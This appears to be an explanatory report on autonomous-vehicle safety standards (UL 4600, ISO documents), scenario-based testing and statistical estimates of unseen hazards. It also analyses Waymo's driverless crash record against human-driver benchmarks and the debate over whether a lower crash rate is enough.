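UL 4600, an American standard written for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case. It lists many points, called prompts, for the developer to consider, including unusual conditions within the operational design domain (ODD). According to Koopman and Widen, one highly recommended prompt is to add up the risks of the whole vehicle. Under ISO 26262, companies tend to judge each hazard separately, which can hide a large total risk. If a car had 1,000 hazards and each caused a death once in a billion hours, the car would cause a death every million hours, about the rate that Mobileye's researchers estimated for human drivers.

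Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, argues that the lesson of the Tempe crash is to make sure the safety driver is engaged, since developers should expect an immature system to fail and a lone driver to lose attention. The safety case for a road test therefore has to show that the driver is alert, has enough time to respond and can successfully take over. Uber's operator could take over by turning the wheel, but the software gave no alert during the one-second delay, and Uber had little evidence that its operators were alert.

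UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims in a safety case still hold. For the claim that operators are alert, an indicator could be the share of time they spend looking at the road. The operator in Tempe looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. If Uber had regularly measured this from its cameras, it might have found the problem before the crash. Another indicator could be how often the car reclassifies an object while tracking it.

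A weakness of UL 4600 is that the developer decides what "safe" means in its own safety case. The standard can require a company to state and defend its threshold, but it doesn't guarantee that the threshold is strict. A poor safety case could also list an inattentive operator as a safeguard.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses Assurance 2.0, a method that adds "defeaters", or reasons why an argument might be wrong. An obvious defeater for the claim that an operator will intervene is that people are poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable. The NTSB cites research on this from long before the crash.

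### The newer ISO documents

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems from design to daily operation. It replaced a 2020 technical report and added formal requirements. Developers must define criteria for acceptable risk, and the document includes worked examples. It also covers the support a system needs from outside the car, which ran short in the San Francisco blackout. This support includes instructions for first responders and the organisation of a robotaxi service.

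ISO/TS 5083 wouldn't have applied to Uber's test, because it does not cover safety during development. It also exempts systems already in operation or under development when it came out in April 2025, according to ISO. Many of today's robotaxis could be exempt. ISO has listed the document for revision since December 2025.

The other new document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI components in production vehicles. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 moves the focus from program code to training data and development tools. For a classifier like Uber's, engineers would have to specify the inputs it must handle, and could then check whether the training data contained enough examples of people walking with bicycles at night.

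However, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* also points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for each AI component. This is difficult because the same classifier could be good enough for one car and dangerous in another, depending on the rest of the system. If the software keeps an object's previous positions, calling a pedestrian a bicycle for half a second may do no harm. In Uber's design, the same mistake erased the positions that showed the pedestrian in Tempe was crossing the road.

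More documents are on the way. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists 102 standards in progress in this field.

### Testing with scenarios

Developers can't wait for every hazard to appear on the road, so they also test the software on a collection of scenarios. They usually start with recorded driving. Reichenbächer and colleagues describe a method that labels each vehicle's movements, such as "changes lane to the right" and "slows down". Developers can then search for a sequence of labels to find, for example, every cut-in followed by braking. The method also fits a curve to each movement to preserve the speeds and distances, so a simulator can replay the scene.

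Engineers then vary the scene by making the other car cut in closer or brake harder, or by adding rain. Volvo did this after the Tempe crash, varying the woman's walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. Variation can show how close a system is to failing, but it may not reveal a new kind of event. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) notes that most methods begin with real events and are unlikely to find situations that nobody has imagined. Software that generates entirely new scenes may find some, but this work is at an early stage.

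Coverage measures how much of the possible driving a collection of scenarios represents. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) distinguishes whether the scenarios cover the ODD from whether they include everything relevant in the recordings. Scenarios drawn from recordings made only in dry weather could include every relevant event in those recordings and still cover the ODD poorly.

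Coverage also depends on how finely a team divides up the possibilities. Six yes-or-no features, such as "rain" and "pedestrian present", give 64 combinations, and 20 give more than a million. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) analysed 1,104 hours of simulated driving, cut into 113,767 segments. In its most detailed classification, 3,702 classes still never appeared. These were too many to examine one by one, so the researchers looked for missing pairs of features instead.

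A team can calculate how much driving it needs to find every category above a chosen frequency. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) does this with the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many random coupons a person must collect to get a full set. If a category makes up a proportion p of all scenarios, the probability that it is missing from n recorded scenarios is about

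e^(−pn)

Suppose there are 1,000 rare categories and each makes up one scenario in 100,000. After 300,000 scenarios, each category has a 95% chance of having appeared, but about 50 will still be missing. The team would need almost a million scenarios to be 95% confident of having seen them all. Even then, it would know little about rarer categories.

### Estimating the hazards nobody has seen

How often a team has encountered each known hazard can indicate how many hazards are left to find. If most have turned up repeatedly, the list may be nearly complete, but if most have turned up only once, there are probably many more.

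The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method from 1953, makes this precise. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) applies it to species, and it works in the same way for hazards. If a team has recorded n hazardous events, and f₁ kinds of hazard have occurred exactly once, the probability that the next event will be of a new kind is about

f₁/n

Suppose two companies each record 200 hazardous events in a million miles. The first finds 10 kinds that each occurred 20 times, so f₁ is zero and the list is probably close to complete. The second finds 150 kinds that occurred once and 25 that occurred twice, so its estimate is 150/200, or 75%. If it fixed all 175 kinds, its cars would still have about 150 hazardous events in the next million miles.

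A related formula estimates how many new kinds will appear if the team drives the same distance again. It takes the number of kinds seen once, subtracts the number seen twice, adds the number seen three times, and so on. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) illustrates it with a naturalist's record of butterflies, in which 118 species were caught once, 74 twice and 44 three times. The full calculation predicts 75 new species if the trapping is repeated for the same length of time. The second company could expect 150 − 25 = 125 new kinds of hazard.

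In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman shows that testing may help little when hazards are this varied. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise every million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 equally likely kinds of surprise, the developer will see each about ten times and may be able to fix them all. If there are 100,000 equally likely kinds, the developer will see only about 1% of them. Fixing those would increase the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

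These estimates assume that future driving resembles the driving already recorded, so a new city or season can make them too optimistic. They also depend on how the team groups its hazards. If the second company treated every event involving a pedestrian as one kind, many of its 150 would merge and the list would look more complete. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which adapts the method to machine learning, stresses that the categories must capture the differences that affect reliability. Whether a pedestrian was walking with a bicycle probably affected the reliability of Uber's software.

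### Should the definition of safety change?

Koopman and Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the standards define safety too narrowly, so better testing isn't enough. They identify several problems that a focus on the risk of injury can miss.

A car that deliberately breaks the law by rolling through stop signs might reduce total harm by causing fewer rear-end collisions, but Koopman and Widen expect that many people would still consider the risk unreasonable. Another concern is risk that falls on a particular group. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 robotaxi incidents, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. This count doesn't prove that the cars drove worse there, since the district also has an unusually large number of emergencies.

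A good overall safety figure can also hide a dangerous part of the system. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than ordinary traffic. All of the improvement comes from emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same cars would be even safer with a human driving. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". Uber's car was even worse off because Uber had switched off the emergency braking that might have compensated for its software.

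Koopman and Widen propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints rather than a single level of risk. One constraint would limit total risk, and others could protect particular groups or forbid certain behaviour. For example, a robotaxi might have to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if its software calculates no risk of a collision. Their definition of a loss also includes damage to property and the environment, and wider harm to society.

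They anticipate the reply that the existing definitions can cover all this. ISO 26262 already ties unreasonable risk to society's moral concepts, so engineers could use it to reject a car that breaks the law or endangers one group unfairly. A patient who dies because a robotaxi blocked an ambulance has also suffered physical harm. UL 4600 goes further by counting damage to property and the environment as losses and letting a safety case include other criteria.

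The existing wording can probably be read this broadly, but Koopman and Widen object that companies have an incentive to choose whichever reading makes compliance cheapest. They add that a standard should be clear without outside interpretation. This is a good reason to make the constraints explicit, but it leaves open who chooses them and what happens when they conflict. After the collision on 5th Street, for example, a rule to clear the lane for an ambulance would have conflicted with a rule to stay still while somebody might be under the car. Designers would still have to rank the constraints, as they do in a rulebook.

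### Before the first passenger

ISO and UL standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them binding. At the time of the Tempe crash, NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or approve them. Arizona required little of companies that tested with a person in the car. The NTSB later recommended that NHTSA require self-assessments from anyone testing on public roads, according to NHTSA (2020).

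The new United Nations regulation will require a safety case in the countries that apply it. California and Britain have their own tests for authorising vehicles.

Before a car carries passengers, a safety case can show that engineers have looked for hazards systematically, that the car handles known hazards in tests, and that somebody is responsible for each assumption. An outside assessor can then challenge the weakest parts. An assessor would not have needed to predict the exact crash in Tempe to question the decision to rely on one operator.

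A developer can't show that its list of hazards is complete. Koopman and Widen criticise ISO 21448 for presuming that developers can reduce the risk to an acceptable level before release, although the standard also requires monitoring afterwards. UL 4600 allows for considerable uncertainty to remain, and uses performance indicators to detect where the safety case was wrong. This approach is more realistic, but it means that people on the road bear some of the risk while the company learns.

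A company can limit that risk by starting with few cars and an easy ODD, and by deciding in advance what evidence would make it stop. For example, a safety case might claim that a robotaxi enters a closed freeway lane less than once per ten million miles. If two cars did so in the first 100,000 miles, the claim would almost certainly be false, even if nobody was hurt. The company could then keep its cars off freeways until it found the cause, without waiting for a regulator's order.

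## Waymo's crash record: safety measured by results

A safety case predicts how a car will perform, and crash data can later show whether the prediction was right. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo compares the cars' crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

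| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | −82% |

The counts in the first three rows are approximate, calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. Every row includes crashes that other people caused, and an injury counts whether the person was inside or outside the Waymo.

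Chance matters most in the first row, which counts only three serious crashes. The 95% confidence interval for that count runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the benchmark of 58 is right, this corresponds to a reduction in serious crashes of between 85% and 99%. The same calculation for all injury crashes gives 79% to 85%. These intervals don't include error in the benchmark, which could be larger than the error from chance.

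### Which crashes the cars avoid

The largest difference is at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against a benchmark of 404. They had 2 crashes involving no other road user, against a benchmark of 72. Rear-end crashes had the smallest reduction, 48%, and account for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, almost half the total.

A car that never rear-ends anyone but can't stop others from rear-ending it should have about half as many rear-end crashes as human drivers. Each two-car rear-end crash has one car that hits and one in front, so human drivers should be in front in about half of the benchmark's 169 crashes, or 85, which is close to Waymo's 88.

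Jang (2026) found a similar pattern in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, which covers all the companies that report driverless crashes to NHTSA. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Together these figures suggest that Waymo's cautious driving does not make other people hit its cars more often, at least in crashes that injure someone.

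Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers also differs between cities, mostly because human crash rates do. Waymo's rate was between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in all five areas, while the human benchmark ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. As a result, the reduction was 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles, and Waymo could raise its overall percentage just by moving cars from Los Angeles to San Francisco.

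Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes has been stable as its mileage has grown. Jang notes that an earlier study found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal article by Waymo's researchers, later covered 56.7 million miles. It found 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%, and no crash type was significantly more common than among human drivers. By March 2026 the total had passed 220 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes, the same figure it reported three months later.

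### Building the human benchmark

The benchmark starts with the number of human-driven cars in police-reported crashes, divided by the miles people drove. Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues set out the method in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023). They use records from the counties where Waymo operates and include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use. The current comparison leaves out freeways.

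Crash rates also vary within a city and are generally higher in dense districts. With a method from Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Waymo therefore weights each district by how much its cars drive there. The benchmark is

B = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where w is a district's share of Waymo's miles and r is the human crash rate in that district.

An example with two kinds of road shows what happens without such weights. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles on city streets and 1 on freeways, and drive equally far on each, so their average is 2.5. Fleet A matches the human crash rate on each kind of road but drives 90% of its miles on freeways. Fleet B drives only on city streets and has half the human crash rate there.

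| | Crashes per million miles | Against the human average | Against humans on the same roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 1.3 | 48% fewer | No difference |
| Fleet B | 2 | 20% fewer | 50% fewer |

The unweighted comparison makes the worse fleet look better. This will matter when Waymo adds freeway driving to its results. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides separate benchmarks for freeways and surface streets.

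A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the number of crashed vehicles per mile, not the number of crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but 1.9 crashes, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Using the lower figure would make robotaxis look almost twice as bad by comparison.

NHTSA estimates that police records miss 32% of injury crashes because people don't report them, so Waymo raises its injury benchmark to compensate. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 74%. The correction comes from national data and may not suit every city, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

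Waymo's comparison with human drivers doesn't account for some driving conditions. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day. None of its five areas gets much snow, so the comparison provides no evidence about driving in snow.

The benchmark also describes average drivers, including drunk and tired ones, rather than the careful and competent driver of British law. To calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers, Waymo would need to know how many miles they drive, and nobody has that figure. In the earlier example, impaired drivers raised the average to 1.9 times the careful rate. At that ratio, an 82% reduction against the average would still be a 66% reduction against careful drivers.

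Older cars in the human fleet seem to explain little of the difference between Waymo's record and that of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo of liability insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Compared with all human drivers, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. Compared with people driving recent models, it had 86% and 90% fewer. Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on whether someone called the police.

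### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published an analysis in July 2026. Companies have had to report even tiny scrapes to NHTSA, so from 736 reports filed from 2021 to 2024, IIHS researchers kept only the 22% describing crashes that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 64 of these involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

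For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Results varied more between cities. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

The IIHS result for San Francisco looks very different from Waymo's 90%, but the two are compatible because IIHS included crashes without injuries and covered earlier years. The choice of benchmark may also contribute, since Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and a plain city average would probably be lower. Anyone quoting a percentage for San Francisco should specify which crashes it covers.

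Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside to injure, which also complicates comparisons with human drivers. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, somebody was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

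Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is convincing evidence that the cars avoid violent crashes. The Waymo's own airbags deploy 95% less often than those in human-driven cars, which may be the most relevant figure for someone deciding whether to ride in a Waymo.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

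Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they need far more miles. If fatal crashes happen at a rate r per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a company needs enough miles to bring this probability down to 5%:

n = −ln(0.05)/r

The 3/n rule also comes from this formula, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the formula to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a higher human rate for 2022, about 1.34, which lowers the distance to 224 million miles.

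Waymo has now passed the second figure and nearly reached the first, but the formula assumes no deaths. The company does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its three crashes with serious injury or death include any fatal ones, so the number in its data is between zero and three. The true number could be slightly higher, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category while waiting for the police report. The table gives the highest fatal crash rate consistent with each count, at 95% confidence.

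| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

If Waymo had no fatal crashes over this distance, that would be just enough to show that its fatal crash rate is below the 2022 national figure. Even one fatal crash, whoever caused it, would make the evidence too weak, because a fleet as deadly as human drivers in 2022 would have a 12% chance of having one or none.

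The national rate is also a crude benchmark, because it includes rural roads and freeways and counts people killed instead of cars involved. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, provides local rates for the 50 largest American urban areas for use in future comparisons. Waymo accepts that its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

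The drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, since the same violent impacts cause both, but it doesn't guarantee one. A rare failure, such as driving into a flooded creek with a passenger aboard, could kill people without first causing many injuries.

More driving will make it easier to compare death rates. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would reach a billion in early 2030. Human drivers at the 2022 rate would cause about 13 deaths over a billion miles, so if Waymo's total were three by then, that would be strong evidence that its cars are less deadly.

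### New software, old miles

By then Waymo will have changed its software many times. The 271 million miles already cover many versions, and a single release introduced the fault that made cars pass school buses, so crash rates from earlier versions may be a poor guide to the safety of new ones.

A long record can also hide a recent deterioration. Suppose a new release had doubled the rate of injury crashes throughout June 2026. Waymo's cars drive about 17 million miles a month, so they would have had about 23 injury crashes that month instead of 11. The overall reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%. Anyone who looked at June alone would probably have noticed the increase.

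Deaths are too rare to judge each software release separately. Even at the 2022 human rate, the fleet would be involved in only about one death every four or five months. To show that one version was less deadly than human drivers, Waymo would have to run it unchanged for 13 months without a death. It would be absurd to leave known faults unfixed that long to get cleaner statistics.

Waymo combines crash data from different software releases because smaller samples give less certain results, and points out that studies of emergency braking even combine data from different manufacturers. This pooling is reasonable because most updates leave much of the system unchanged, so miles driven on earlier releases still provide some evidence. But the combined crash record can't replace the safety case, which Waymo relies on to decide whether a new release is ready.

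### Other companies and other places

Waymo's results are weak evidence of how safe its competitors are. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company published its driverless mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said the federal data system was not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

The limited evidence suggests that automated driving systems differ greatly in how often they crash. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, although the two companies had fewer than two million driverless miles between them. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* reports that tests of the open-source system Autoware Universe showed a crash rate of about three per thousand miles,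 roughly 1,000 times the human average. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested. It is not a commercial robotaxi, but SAE's definitions put it at Level 4, the same level as commercial robotaxis.

Jang compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. This method includes every company, but about 79% of the driverless crashes involved Waymos. A company could also have a good mix of crashes and still crash too often.

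Waymo's results may not hold everywhere. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Good results in five areas are encouraging for a sixth with similar streets and weather, but they are weaker evidence that the cars would be safe in a snowy one.

### Is a lower crash rate enough?

People in the industry disagreed about such figures before Waymo had many of them. In 50 interviews between 2019 and 2021, developers, researchers and policymakers in Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States talked about safety in two main ways. Some saw safety as performance, which enough miles and good statistics would demonstrate. Others started from the design and wanted to know why the system behaved as it did, how it could fail and how it had been tested.

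An AI specialist in the first group compared driving software to vaccines, which people accept because the benefits outweigh the harm, even if they don't understand how they work. A safety engineer in the second group asked how anybody could trust a failure rate without understanding the design behind it. Another interviewee said a hundred miles of straight road between two junctions was insignificant.

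Waymo's record addresses part of the second group's criticism, because most of its miles are on busy city streets and the comparison adjusts for location. It doesn't show why the cars crash less, so it can't show in which conditions they might stop doing so.

The case for judging by results is strongest when delaying deployment would lead to more crashes. Waymo cites modelling by RAND, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. In the model, the cars improve over time, but people keep crashing while they wait. According to Waymo's figures, its cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the benchmark, so stopping the whole service for three months would lead to about 155 more injury crashes if human drivers covered the same miles.

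That "if" matters, because some passengers would otherwise take a bus, walk or stay at home. Suppose robotaxis drive y miles and replace x miles of human driving. Injury crashes fall as long as

0.67y < 3.77x

so the service prevents injuries overall if more than about 18% of its miles replace human driving. Waymo claims that it could cause a net increase in crashes only by raising total mileage by over 80%. This understates the benefit when robotaxis replace cars, since each mile of human driving avoided offsets more than five robotaxi miles. But it overlooks the case in which most passengers come from public transport, where even a small increase in traffic could add crashes. Koopman therefore also wants to count harm per person in the population, as public health researchers do.

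His main objection is that a total can hide who gets hurt, as in the example where road deaths halve but pedestrian deaths double. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he adds a hypothetical case in which how people die also matters. Automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light.

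Koopman treats a low crash rate as only one requirement, as he and Widen do in the constraints they propose. It can't make up for extra risk to a particular group, reckless driving or blocked emergency vehicles. But he doesn't ask for perfection, and he sees no reason to hold a company's cars back once it meets all the requirements. He also considers crash rates necessary, because a search for specific defects can miss a generally poor driver. A fleet that drove like an average 18-year-old might have no fault that a recall could fix, yet make the roads more dangerous.

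Waymo's record meets some of these requirements. Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all fell by more than 80%, so the cars have not protected their passengers at the expense of those groups. But the data have no separate category for road workers or for children getting off a school bus. The comparison counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, so it excludes cases such as a patient waiting 40 minutes because a robotaxi has blocked an ambulance.

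The two sides therefore disagree mainly about a company that does well on crashes but fails another requirement, as Waymo did in 2026. Those who judge by results can fairly object that taking all its cars off the road would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. But a regulator can apply Koopman's requirements by restricting only the driving that fails them. California did this on freeways, without waiting for a crash, and left the city service running. The restriction may still lead to more injuries, but Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, so it can't show how many.
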